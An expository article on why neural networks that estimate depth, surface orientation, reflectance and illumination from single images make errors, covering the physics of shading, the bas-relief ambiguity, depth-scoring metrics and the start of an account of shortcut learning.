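# How learned vision systems misjudge depth, surface orientation, reflectance and illumination

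## How surfaces and light produce an image

One of the oldest tasks in computer vision is to work out from a single photograph how far away each surface is, which way it faces, how much light its material reflects and how much light falls on it. In *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978) called separate maps of these properties intrinsic images, a name still in use. Researchers now train neural networks to produce the maps. In *Monocular Depth Estimation Based On Deep Learning*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out that a network that estimates depth from an ordinary camera can stand in for a laser scanner, whose size and power consumption limit its use on drones and other small robots.

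Discussing the errors in the maps requires knowing the physics of how a scene produces an image and how researchers score a map against the truth.

### The four quantities

Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface visible at a pixel. Barrow and Tenenbaum measured it along the line of sight, while the textbook chapter *Shading* measures it from the image plane. The difference matters little at the centre of a picture and more at the corners.

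The surface normal at a point is the vector of length one perpendicular to the surface there. It gives the direction the surface faces. It has three components, but two numbers are enough to specify it because its length is fixed.

Reflectance, or albedo, is the fraction of incoming light that a matte surface reflects. Oxford University Press's *Illusions of Lighting*, an online demonstration for psychology students, contrasts white paper, which reflects most of the light that hits it, with a chocolate bar, which absorbs most of it. Illumination is the light that reaches the surface from a lamp, from the sky or by reflection off a nearby wall.

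Shading is the variation in image brightness that comes from light and surface orientation, not from paint. *Shading* suggests looking at a uniformly painted white ball in a room lit by a single bulb. The ball is brightest where it faces the bulb, and brightness falls off equally in all directions from there. The pattern stays in the same place on the ball when the observer walks around.

### The matte-surface equation

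An ideal matte surface, which the literature calls Lambertian, looks equally bright from every viewpoint. For such a surface under one distant lamp, the image intensity at a pixel is

I = ρ × max(0, n · l) × E

Here ρ is the reflectance, n the surface normal, l the unit vector pointing from the surface to the lamp, and E the strength of the light. The product n · l is the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction to the lamp. It appears because a tilted patch catches less light than one that faces the lamp directly. Without the floor at zero, a surface that faces away from the lamp would have negative brightness. In lecture notes from the University of Washington, a small plus sign after the bracket marks this floor.

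The floor also gives the first of two kinds of shadow. An attached shadow is the dark side of an object, where the surface faces away from the light and the cosine has dropped to zero or below. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Grounded Attached Shadow Detection Using Approximate 3D Geometry and Light Direction*, compute a first map of attached shadows from just this, the sign of the product of normal and light direction. A cast shadow is a region that one object shields from a light source that would otherwise reach it. The ground in the shadow of a tree may face the sun directly, so the cosine is large; what has dropped is E. A normal and a light direction at one pixel are therefore enough to find the dark side of an object, but a cast shadow depends on geometry somewhere else in the scene. (Hu and colleagues sort shadows by where they fall, on the object itself or on another surface,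 so the shadow of a nose on a cheek counts as attached for them. By the physical definition it is a cast shadow.)

Real shadows are rarely black because light from the sky and neighbouring surfaces reaches them. Barrow and Tenenbaum allowed for this by adding a uniform background light to their model.

Specular reflection breaks the equation more seriously. A mirror reflects each ray at the angle at which it arrived, on the opposite side of the normal, so the brightness of a point depends on where the camera is. Most glossy objects mix matte and specular reflection. *Hypersim* (Roberts, Ramapuram and colleagues, 2020), a collection of computer-rendered indoor scenes, splits every image into matte reflectance times matte illumination, plus a residual for highlights and other effects that change with the viewpoint. Illumination has a slightly different meaning here, because the illumination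 layer must already include the cosine for the layers to add up to the image, whereas Barrow and Tenenbaum kept the strength of the light and the angle separate.

### From depth to orientation

Depth and orientation are not independent, since the normal follows from the slope of the depth map. Let x run to the right, y upwards and z away from the camera. Write p for the change in depth per step to the right and q for the change per step upwards. The normal that faces the camera is then

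n = (p, q, −1) / √(p² + q² + 1)

A wall whose depth grows by one metre for every metre to the right has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives n = (0.71, 0, −0.71), a slant of 45 degrees. With a lamp right beside the camera, the cosine is 0.71, and the wall sends back 71% of the light that it would return if it faced the lamp. (Textbooks differ over the signs, because some measure z towards the viewer.)

The formula assumes parallel lines of sight. For a real camera, software first uses the focal length to place each pixel in three-dimensional space. *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), which introduced the depth network Marigold, then obtains normals by fitting a small plane to each block of three by three pixels. A depth map can therefore be a few centimetres off everywhere and still have excellent slopes, while tiny ripples can make the normals useless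 even when the distances are good.

### Why one image is not enough

A pixel value of 0.2 can arise in at least three ways. If the surface faces the lamp, so that the cosine is 1, white paper with a reflectance of 0.8 gives this value in dim light of strength 0.25 (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), and dark paper with a reflectance of 0.2 gives it in full light (0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2). White paper in full light also gives 0.2 if it is turned about 75.5 degrees away from the lamp, where the cosine is 0.25. The pixel value alone does not distinguish these cases. Barrow and Tenenbaum observed that black paper in bright sunlight may reflect more light than white paper in shadow.

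A photograph supplies too few equations to determine reflectance, surface orientation and lighting. Each pixel of a grey photograph gives one number, which the equation sets equal to a product with six unknowns. Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, count one for the reflectance, one for the strength of the light, and two each for the directions of the surface normal and the lamp. With a single distant lamp, all pixels share its strength and direction, but N pixels still give N equations for 3N + 3 unknowns. Deriving the normals from one depth map reduces the unknowns to 2N + 3. Colour triples the equations to 3N, but paint and lamp then have three values each, so the unknowns rise to 4N + 5.

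Even when reflectance and illumination are known exactly, each pixel provides only one brightness value for two unknown surface slopes. Adelson and Pentland conclude more generally that nobody can separate reflectance from shading, which multiply to produce brightness, without making assumptions about regularities in the world.

Depth is even harder to recover, because the equation contains only its slope, through the surface normal. If a matte wall and its lamp move back from the camera together, the wall's pixels keep the same brightness. The image also leaves overall size ambiguous. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) gives the example of a normal room and a dollhouse. To estimate distance in metres, a network must use something other than the brightness of a patch, such as the familiar size of a chair.

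### How a network learns the maps

A depth network takes the pixel values of an image and returns a depth estimate for each pixel. It is trained by regression: a program compares the output with a measured depth map, computes a loss (the mean squared difference, in the basic version that Zhao and colleagues describe) and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The program repeats this over many images; Eigen and colleagues used 120,000 for indoor scenes. The same procedure trains a network to estimate surface normals if the target is a three-component vector per pixel, or reflectance if the target is a reflectance value. This basic procedure does not use the matte-surface equation. The network learns whatever regularities in the training images lower the loss.

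Much depends on the measured maps, called ground truth. The most direct way to get them is with an instrument that supplies its own light, such as a laser rangefinder. Barrow and Tenenbaum reproduced early rangefinder images, which contain no shadows. Ground truth for reflectance is harder to get. Bell, Bala and Snavely (2014), in *Intrinsic images in the wild*, describe this difficulty as an obstacle for the field, and their own collection relies on people who compared pairs of points in photographs. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, compared eleven depth collections and found that no real-world collection combined many diverse scenes with dense and accurate depth.

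| Source | What it supplies | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared depth camera | Depth in metres at most pixels | NYU Depth, 464 indoor scenes | Short range, trouble in sunlight, gaps at windows and shiny surfaces |
| Laser scanner (LiDAR) | Depth in metres at scattered points | KITTI, street scenes from a car | Sparse; scanner and camera record at slightly different moments |
| Matching of two or more photographs | Depth up to an unknown scale, sometimes also an unknown shift | MegaDepth, ReDWeb | Reconstructions from many photographs lose moving objects |
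| Rendering | Depth, normals, reflectance and illumination at every pixel | Hypersim, 77,400 images of 461 indoor scenes | Only scenes that artists have modelled |
| Human comparison | Which of two points is darker, or nearer | Intrinsic Images in the Wild, over 5,000 photographs | Scattered pairs, no absolute values |

The gaps at windows and shiny surfaces affect training and can also affect testing. Eigen and colleagues leave pixels without a measured depth out of the loss, so the network receives no correction there. In *SpatialArena*, a comparison of 52 models, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their laser scanner returns nothing from reflections, and for single-image depth they keep only views that their software reconstructed well.

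Some ground truth is the output of a network. Hu and colleagues ran an existing depth model on their shadow photographs and converted its depth maps into normals, so any mistake in those maps carries over into the normals their own system uses. Reflectance research still relies on rendering and human comparison. For example, the test sets in *LightCity* (2026), a paper on outdoor city scenes, include the rendered images of Hypersim and the human comparisons of Intrinsic Images in the Wild.

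### Scoring a depth map

Many depth networks do not output depth in metres. Ranftl and colleagues trained theirs partly on stereo frames from 3D films with unrecorded camera settings. Such frames yield inverse depth (one divided by depth) only up to an unknown multiplier and offset. Their loss therefore ignores both and gives the network no information about absolute size. To score such a prediction, evaluators first apply scale-and-shift alignment. They choose, usually by least squares, the multiplier a and offset b that bring a × prediction + b as close as possible to the measured values.

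The field mainly uses two scores, AbsRel and δ1, and *OpenDepth* (2026) gives the standard formulas. AbsRel is the absolute depth error divided by the true depth, averaged over all pixels with a measured depth. δ1 is the share of pixels where the larger of the predicted and true depths is less than 1.25 times the smaller.

Suppose a network outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three pixels whose true depths are 3, 12 and 15 metres. The order is right, but the numbers are far too small. Fitting a scale a and a shift b by least squares gives a = 6 and b = −2, so the aligned depths are 4, 10 and 16 metres.

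| Pixel | Output | Aligned depth (m) | True depth (m) | Error ÷ true depth | Larger ÷ smaller | Within 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.333 | 1.33 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.167 | 1.20 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 0.067 | 1.07 | yes |

AbsRel is the mean of the fifth column, 0.189, and δ1 is two thirds. The first and third pixels are both one metre off, but the nearer one adds five times as much to AbsRel. The best AbsRel that Chen and colleagues found for single images on public test sets was 0.049. At that level nearly every pixel passes the 1.25 test, so Chen and colleagues also report the share of pixels within a factor of 1.03, and *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) uses a threshold of about 1.028 for the same score.

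The example fits the output to depth. For networks that predict inverse depth, the evaluator fits to inverse depth and then converts back. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of alignment can change scores by more than the gap between two models. Alignment also hides one kind of error completely. If a network flattens a scene so that every difference in depth is half its true size, a multiplier of two restores it, and the AbsRel is zero. The raw map would still have the wrong slopes, and so the wrong normals. Normals are usually scored by the angle between the predicted and true directions, but Chen and colleagues compute this angle from the aligned depth, after alignment has removed the flattening.

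A score of this kind measures the size of an error but does not identify its cause. Suppose a network assigns the white sheet in dim light a reflectance of 0.2. The photograph may not contain enough information to determine the reflectance. Or it may contain that information, perhaps in the lit table beside the sheet, but the network equates dark pixels with dark paint because that rule worked on most of the training images. The training images may also have included hardly any dim rooms. Each explanation predicts different mistakes on other pictures and suggests a different repair. The cause is just as uncertain when a network gets a distance, a slant or the position of a shadow wrong.

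## Ambiguity as the source of error

The oldest explanation for a wrong map is that the photograph is ambiguous. Many different scenes could have produced the same pixels, and a vision system has to choose one, sometimes wrongly. If this explanation is right, even a perfect system makes errors, because neither training data nor computing power adds information to an image. The best any system can do is choose the most likely scene, so it will get ordinary scenes right but misjudge unusual ones.

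Researchers worked out this account between the 1970s and the 1990s, before neural networks became the main method for the task. Most of it is geometry and optics, so it applies to neural networks as much as to the hand-written programs of the time.

### Barrow and Tenenbaum's simple world

Barrow and Tenenbaum give the example of a painted wall whose brightness changes gradually from one end to the other. A person who sees the whole wall attributes the change to the lighting, because the straight edges suggest a flat surface. Seen through a tube that hides the edges, the same patch could just as well be a surface that curves away from the lamp. The rest of an image can therefore resolve the ambiguity of a fragment, provided that the viewer assumes something about how surfaces and light usually behave.

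To find out how much such assumptions can achieve, they defined a world simple enough to analyse completely, and compared it to coloured Play-Doh outdoors. Objects are smooth, without creases, and each has a single matte colour. Light comes from a distant sun and a uniform background. The program knows the strength of both and the direction of the sun, and it gets one noise-free picture.

In this world, the brightness inside a region shows whether the region is sunlit or in shadow. Brightness varies with the surface normal where the sun reaches a curved surface, and is constant where only the uniform background light arrives. (Barrow and Tenenbaum exclude flat sunlit surfaces because their brightness would also be constant.) The reflectance of a shadowed region is then its brightness divided by the background light. Its shape doesn't affect its brightness, so a bumpy region would look the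 same as a smooth one.

Edges provide more information because, under Barrow and Tenenbaum's initial assumptions, a step in brightness can arise only at the outline of an object or the border of a cast shadow. They later relaxed these assumptions to allow paint edges and creases, which gives four types of edge under direct light.

| Edge | Depth | Orientation | Reflectance | Illumination | How to recognise it |
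|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a smooth object | Jumps | Jumps | Usually jumps | May jump | Reflectances calculated along the near side agree |
| Border of a cast shadow | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Jumps | The darker side has constant brightness |
| Paint edge | Continuous | Continuous | Jumps | Continuous | The ratio of brightness across the edge is the same all along it |
| Crease with both faces visible | Continuous | Jumps | May jump | May jump | Brightness varies on both sides, and neither the outline test nor the ratio test succeeds |

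To test whether the region on one side of an outline is the nearer object, the program calculates the region's reflectance at points along the outline. At the outline of a smooth object, the surface is just turning out of sight, so its normal is perpendicular to both the line of sight and the outline in the picture. This gives the surface orientation without using shading. Since the program knows the lights, it can then calculate how much light reaches each point and divide the brightness by that amount to get the reflectance. The object has only one colour, so the reflectance must be the same at every point. If it is, the region is the nearer object.

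The edges supply firm values at the borders of regions, and constraints carry these values inwards. Within each map, every value moves towards the average of its neighbours, except across an edge. Between maps, the program enforces three constraints at every pixel: reflectance times illumination must equal the brightness, the illumination must fit the normal, and the normal must fit the slope of the depth map. A reflectance found at the outline therefore spreads over the whole object. Once the reflectance is known, the brightness of each interior pixel gives the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction of the sun. Smoothness then narrows down the normals, and adding up the slopes gives relative depth. The error from one wrongly labelled edge would spread in the same way into all four maps.

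Barrow and Tenenbaum had programmed only parts of this scheme, but their analysis on paper showed that full recovery is generally impossible even in the Play-Doh world, where the lighting is known. The interior of a shadow, or a surface seen through a hole that hides its outline, has to be guessed. If the lighting is unknown, the program also needs an assumption, such as a white surface at the brightest point, to tell strong light from high reflectance. Barrow and Tenenbaum still thought that in natural scenes the evidence usually favours the correct interpretation by a wide margin.

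### What each explanation costs

The catalogue of edges lists possible explanations but gives little basis for choosing among them. Adelson and Pentland addressed this choice with a story about a theatre workshop. A customer brings in a picture of a three-by-three grid of grey parallelograms and asks for a stage set that looks exactly like it. Most people see the picture as a folded sheet with painted stripes. The workshop's painter, sheet-metal worker and lighting designer can each reproduce it almost alone.

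| Who plans the set | How the picture comes about | Charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Nine parallelograms painted on a flat sheet | $180 for paint, $5 for a floodlight, $8 for cutting | $193 |
| Lighting designer | Nine shaped spotlights on a plain white sheet | $270 for lights, $8 for cutting | $278 |
| Metalworker | Unpainted metal bent so that it matches from one viewpoint | $120 for cuts, $30 for bends, $5 for a floodlight | $155 |
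| Supervisor | A rectangle with painted stripes, folded twice at right angles | $8 for cutting, $5 for paint, $4 for bends, $30 fee | $47 |

The supervisor's bill is slightly too low. At the listed rate, three painted rectangles cost $15, not $5, and the set also needs a floodlight. The corrected total would be $62, which is still by far the cheapest. An older rule called Retinex attributes every sharp step in brightness to paint, so it would explain this picture the same way the painter does.

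The fees stand for probabilities. If the fee for each ingredient is minus the logarithm of its probability, then adding fees is equivalent to multiplying probabilities (for independent ingredients), and the set with the lowest total fee is the most likely scene. Researchers call such an assumption about likely scenes a prior. Adelson and Pentland admit that they chose the fees so that their story would give the right answer. They propose three better ways to set them: adjust the fees until a program's interpretations match those of human observers, measure people's preferences in experiments, or count how often each kind of scene produces each kind of image. Training a network on many photographs with measured depth resembles the third method, except that nobody writes down the resulting fees.

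Adelson and Pentland also wrote a program for simple folded figures. It starts with a flat sheet and a lamp beside the viewer, then slides the corners towards or away from the viewer until the panels become squares that meet at right angles. It moves the lamp to where shading explains as many brightness edges as possible, and attributes the remaining edges to paint. For a zigzag like the one in the story, two greys of paint are enough. But two solutions are equally good, because folding the sheet the other way and moving the lamp from above to below gives the same picture. Which one the program reaches depends on where it starts. People who stare at the figure also see the folds reverse, and the apparent direction of the light reverses with them.

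### The bas-relief ambiguity

The reversed zigzag is one example of a much larger family of ambiguities. A head carved in low relief may be only a few centimetres deep, yet it can look fully round from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999) proved in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* that shading and shadows cannot reveal this flattening if the surface's reflectance and the lighting are free to change with it.

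Let f(x, y) be the height of the surface towards the viewer at each point of the picture. (Height makes the visible normals have a positive third component; measuring distance from the camera changes only signs.) The transformed surface is

f′ = λf + μx + νy

A λ below 1 flattens the surface, and μ and ν tilt it. The matrix G, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (μ, ν, λ), maps each point on the old surface to the new one.

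Now combine the reflectance ρ and the unit normal n into one vector, b = ρn, and the strength E and direction l of the lamp into another, s = El. For a point that light reaches, the matte-surface equation becomes I = bᵀs, the dot product of the two. Transform them as

b′ = G⁻ᵀb and s′ = Gs

where G⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of G, with rows (1, 0, −μ/λ), (0, 1, −ν/λ) and (0, 0, 1/λ). The new intensity is

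b′ᵀs′ = (G⁻ᵀb)ᵀ(Gs) = bᵀG⁻¹Gs = bᵀs

which equals the old one.

This describes a real scene only if b′ is perpendicular to the new surface, which it is. If t is a direction along the old surface, then Gt is the corresponding direction along the new one, and b′ᵀ(Gt) = bᵀG⁻¹Gt = bᵀt = 0. So b′ points along the new normal, and its length is the new reflectance.

For example, a patch with reflectance 0.5 and normal (0.6, 0, 0.8), lit head-on by a lamp of strength 1, gives I = 0.5. Halving the relief without tilting it (λ = 0.5, μ = ν = 0) changes b = (0.3, 0, 0.4) to b′ = (0.3, 0, 0.8), and s from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.6, 0, 0.4).

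| | Original | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.35, 0, 0.94) |
| Slant away from the viewer | 36.9° | 20.6° |
| Reflectance | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Light vector | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) |
| Strength of the light | 1 | 0.72 |
| Angle between light and line of sight | 36.9° | 56.3° |
| Cosine between normal and light | 1 | 0.81 |
| Intensity | 0.5 | 0.85 × 0.81 × 0.72 = 0.5 |

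Most of the increase in reflectance from 0.5 to 0.85 is a change in overall brightness, since the same λ doubles the reflectance of a patch that faces the viewer. Halving every reflectance and doubling the light leaves the picture unchanged. This returns the facing patch to its original reflectance and leaves the slanted patch at about 0.43, compared with 0.5 originally. A relief of half the depth therefore needs paint only about 15% darker on a surface slanted by 37 degrees.

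Shadows do not resolve the ambiguity either. The dark side of an object depends only on the sign of the dot product of normal and light, which the transformation does not change. A cast shadow falls where a straight ray grazes one point of the surface and lands on another. Since G maps straight lines to straight lines, the transformed ray grazes and lands at the corresponding points, provided that λ is positive. Leonardo da Vinci complained that low reliefs cast foreshortened shadows. Belhumeur and colleagues reply that he overlooked the position of the light, which can be changed to correct the shadows of a single figure. They agree with him about crowded reliefs such as Ghiberti's doors in Florence, where one figure's shadow falls on another.

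The theorem covers every image that any combination of distant lamps can produce from one viewpoint, because the same G works for all of them. A hundred photographs taken from that viewpoint under a hundred unknown lamps would still not determine the depth of the relief. A single photograph is consistent with even more scenes, as the painter's flat sheet shows. Belhumeur and colleagues also proved that, for smooth convex objects, no other transformation of the surface has this property.

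The proof assumes matte surfaces, distant lamps, parallel lines of sight and no light bouncing from one part of the object to another. In principle, bounced light breaks the ambiguity, and so do highlights, because they move when the relief changes. If the paint is known to be uniform, or the lamps to be equally strong, three or more photographs under different lamps leave only the true surface and its inside-out version, and cast shadows can distinguish the two.

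A large enough camera movement helps resolve the ambiguity. Two photographs with ordinary perspective can determine the shape of a rigid object, and three are needed if the lines of sight are parallel. Small movements help much less. In the 1997 conference version of *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille turned a rendered head by 5 degrees, a flattened copy by 7 and an elongated one by 3.5, and the three pictures were nearly identical.

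### How people settle the matter

People rarely notice this ambiguity because they assume, among other things, that light comes from above. A grey disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump to most people, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. Either disc could be a bump or a dent, because setting λ to −1 turns a bump into a dent, and the picture stays the same if the lamp moves to the opposite side.

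Another assumption is convexity, which Barrow and Tenenbaum proposed as a fallback for their program: where the evidence leaves the shape open, treat objects as bulging outwards. In the hollow-face illusion, observers see the inside of a mask as a normal face lit from the opposite direction, and when the mask turns they see it turn the wrong way. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (Bas and Smith, 2019) describes the illusion as a two-way version of the bas-relief ambiguity. The illusion shows how strong a preference for convexity can be, but it is a poor test of a general preference because observers also know that faces are convex.

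Knowledge of objects does not always override assumptions about a room's shape. The Ames room is a lopsided room built to look rectangular through a peephole, and people standing in its two far corners appear to be a giant and a dwarf. Barrow and Tenenbaum point out that observers see the room as rectangular and disregard what they know about human height.

Both illusions are constructed, but Belhumeur and colleagues also report an experiment that used ordinary photographs of sculptures. Jan Koenderink and two colleagues had observers judge the surface orientation at about 300 points in pictures of a torso and an abstract work. Each person's settings formed one consistent surface. The overall shape was right, but the observers consistently misjudged the depth of the relief and its slant, the quantities that λ, μ and ν leave undetermined. This is the best human evidence for the account, because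 the errors went in the predicted direction although the scenes were not designed to mislead. Bas and Smith cite a similar result for faces. After seeing a frontal view, people accepted a computed profile as often as the real one, even when the two differed considerably.

### A search for the likeliest scene

Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, turned the workshop into a working program for photographs of single objects. It minimises

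g(R) + f(Z) + h(L), where R = I − S(Z, L)

Here I is the logarithm of the photograph, Z is the depth map, L is the lighting, and S is the logarithm of the shading that Z and L would produce. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, subtracting S from I leaves R, the logarithm of the reflectance. The functions g, f and h are the penalties on reflectance, shape and lighting.

The search starts from a flat surface in even white light. The program calculates the shading, subtracts it from the photograph, and treats the remainder as reflectance. It then adds up the three penalties, changes the depth map and the lighting slightly to lower the total, and repeats the process a few hundred times. Every shape it tries reproduces the photograph exactly, because the reflectance accounts for whatever the shading does not.

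Barron and Malik derived their penalties for unlikely reflectance, shape and illumination largely from statistics of real objects. Reflectance receives a low penalty if it stays constant over large areas with occasional sharp jumps, and if the object has few different colours, all of them common (neon pink is penalised heavily). Shape receives a low penalty if its curvature rarely changes, the surface turns out of sight at the silhouette, and it mostly faces the viewer. They describe this last penalty as counteracting the bas-relief ambiguity, since it selects, from the family of shapes the ambiguity allows, the one that faces the viewer most squarely. Illumination receives a low penalty if it resembles the lighting in the training set.

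These penalties help the program detect a wrong shape. A wrong shape produces the wrong shading, and subtracting that shading from the image leaves a range of intermediate greys where the object has only two, which raises the reflectance penalty. The same mechanism should fail on a flat card with an airbrushed gradient. Because gradual changes in reflectance carry a high penalty, the program will tend to attribute the gradient to curvature in the card.

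Barron and Malik fitted the penalties on ten objects and tested the program on ten others, including a pear, a turtle and a teabag. In further tests, they removed one penalty at a time or gave the program extra information. The table gives their results for greyscale photographs under laboratory light, with errors in the surface normals converted to degrees.

| Version | Depth error | Error in normals | Reflectance error | Lighting error |
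|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 31.0 | 30.6° | 0.0177 | 0.0103 |
| No fee for facing away from the viewer | 98.1 | 43.3° | 0.0198 | 0.0104 |
| True lighting supplied | 27.3 | 28.3° | 0.0179 | – |
| Separate depth measurement supplied | 3.7 | 13.8° | 0.0176 | 0.0096 |
| Silhouette only, shading ignored | 19.0 | 24.0° | – | – |

Removing the preference for surfaces that face the viewer triples the depth error but hardly worsens the estimates of paint and light. The photograph evidently constrains the shape so loosely that a single assumption determines most of it. The silhouette alone gives a better shape than the full program does with all the shading. In colour photographs under the same light, the full program has slightly better normals than the silhouette (22.4 degrees), but its depth is still no better. Ten objects are a small sample, but shading seems to be a weak source of information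 about shape compared with an outline.

### The objection from further cues

That result supports the main objection to the account, which is that exact ambiguity is too rare in photographs of real scenes to explain why networks misjudge them. Real scenes contain information that the bas-relief theorem assumes away. Cameras have perspective, many surfaces shine, light bounces between walls, and outlines and textures indicate shape without any shading. *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (Kunsberg and Zucker, 2018) shows that a sphere and a saddle can give the same local pattern of equal-brightness lines if the light moves to match, even when the paint is uniform. The paper also argues that such ambiguities shrink at particular places, such as the boundary of an object or a highlight. A system could solve the shape there and work outwards.

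Defenders of the account can reply that ambiguity does not have to be exact to cause errors. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered heads with depth scaled by a factor λ between 0.5 and 1.5, without the change in surface reflectance that the theorem requires. Seen from the front, the images still gave hardly any clue to the true depth. Shading revealed the flattening only when depth was reduced to about a tenth. If a system measures brightness with some noise, a range of shapes will fit its measurements to within that noise.

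Faces are a good test of the objection because a program that reconstructs them can assume a lot about the object. Bas and Smith considered only shapes from a statistical model of human faces and asked how far the positions of features such as the eyes and mouth determine the shape. Because of perspective, a face looks slimmer and its nose larger from 60 centimetres than from 490, so different faces at different distances can produce the same layout of features. In real photographs, the layouts of different people at the same distance were on average more alike than the layouts of one person at two distances. Bas and Smith also found the ambiguity in the output of a neural network. Their analysis covers geometry but not shading, though they cite work by Schönborn and colleagues (2017) in which estimates of the camera's distance remained very uncertain even when based on the full appearance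 of the face.

Additional cues also depend on assumptions. An object's outline indicates surface orientation only where a smooth surface curves out of sight. Barron and Malik note that this is true of the side of a cup but not its rim, so a program that treats the rim like the side gets the wrong surface normal. Texture indicates slant only if the pattern on the surface is even. A white spot on a vase may be either a highlight or a dab of paint.

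Ambiguity explains errors in some quantities better than in others. An ordinary photograph often doesn't determine overall size, depth of relief, or whether a surface looks dark because of its paint or because of dim light. It usually does show which of two objects is in front, because the nearer one covers part of the other. If a network reverses the order of two plainly overlapping chairs, it has failed to use information in the image, so ambiguity doesn't explain the error.

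### Predictions

The account can be tested because it predicts that a system's errors will cancel. If the system picks the wrong scene from those that fit the photograph, reflectance that is too high must go with light that is too weak or a surface turned too far from the lamp, so that the product still matches the pixels. Suppose a network gives the white sheet in dim light from the earlier example a reflectance of 0.2. Ambiguity is a plausible cause if the network's illumination map shows full light at the same place. If the map shows dim light, the product is 0.05 where the image has 0.2, so no scene with those values could have produced the photograph.

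Barron and Malik's program calculates paint as a remainder, so its maps always multiply to the photograph, and that match is not evidence of what caused an error. Their table also suggests that the compensation can be hard to see, because the depth error tripled while the average errors for paint and light barely changed. An exact bas-relief transformation would have required the light to change along with the shape. If a network produces only a depth map, there is no second map to compare, and a researcher would have to look for the matching error in the network's internal activations or in another model's output.

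If an error arises because the photograph lacks the necessary information, people should also have trouble with the image. They should disagree with each other, hesitate, or fall back on assumptions such as light from above. Their errors may still differ in direction from a network's, because a network trained on street scenes and a person who has handled cups all their life may have different priors. When people are quickly and reliably right about an image and a network is wrong, ambiguity is a less likely explanation, but it isn't ruled out, because people may have the better prior.

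Finally, more information about the scene should remove the errors. For depth and orientation, that information is a second photograph from a clearly different position, given to a system that can use it. Bas and Smith expect several views to reduce or remove the ambiguity in faces, though they mention an earlier method for pairs of photographs that became unstable when the camera's settings were unknown. Overall size is still undetermined unless the distance the camera moved is known, because a dollhouse photographed from two nearby points gives the same pair of pictures as a room photographed from two points farther apart. A second viewpoint also can't distinguish a shadow painted on a matte wall from a real one, because they look the same from every position. Moving the lamp can, because only the real shadow changes with the light.

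## Shortcuts as the source of error

Another explanation is that the network has learned to rely on a feature that was correlated with the right answer in its training images, and still relies on it in images where the feature no longer predicts the right answer.

Researchers developed this account mainly on object recognition, where a network only has to name what is in a picture.

### A rule that works until conditions change

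In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In a standard test, researchers split a collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any regularity in the training part is also present in the test part. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

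Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the shape. It could have fit the training images with at least three different rules, or by memorising them.

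| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise each image | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Count white pixels (moons are smaller) | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

A standard test detects only networks that have memorised their training images. A network cannot infer that shape is the intended rule, because nothing in the training images indicates it.

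The same thing happens with real photographs. A network that has learned to detect grass instead of cows fails on a cow at the beach. A network trained to diagnose pneumonia recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will solve the problem, since cows mostly stand on grass.

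### Why training favours the easy cue

When several cues predict the answer, a network tends to rely on the one that is easiest to learn. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the network first picks up a cue that needs only a small change. Once that cue gives the right answer on most images, little loss remains to drive the learning of a harder one. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

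In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They made artificial data with two cues, one correct 90% of the time and the other less often, and then amplified the less reliable one. With enough amplification, networks relied on it more than on the other cue. This bias grew with the number of layers and was barely present in purely linear models.

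They also analysed a simplified case mathematically, a very wide network with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is the amplification of a cue, and μ is half the distance between its averages for the two classes, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has μ = 0.52. The worse cue therefore wins if its signal is more than about 2.4 times as strong. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the threshold is only a rough guide to real networks.

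In images, making a feature larger can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the poorer predictor. This may be why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

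### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence for shortcuts comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters all over an image, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The study examined whether CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur.

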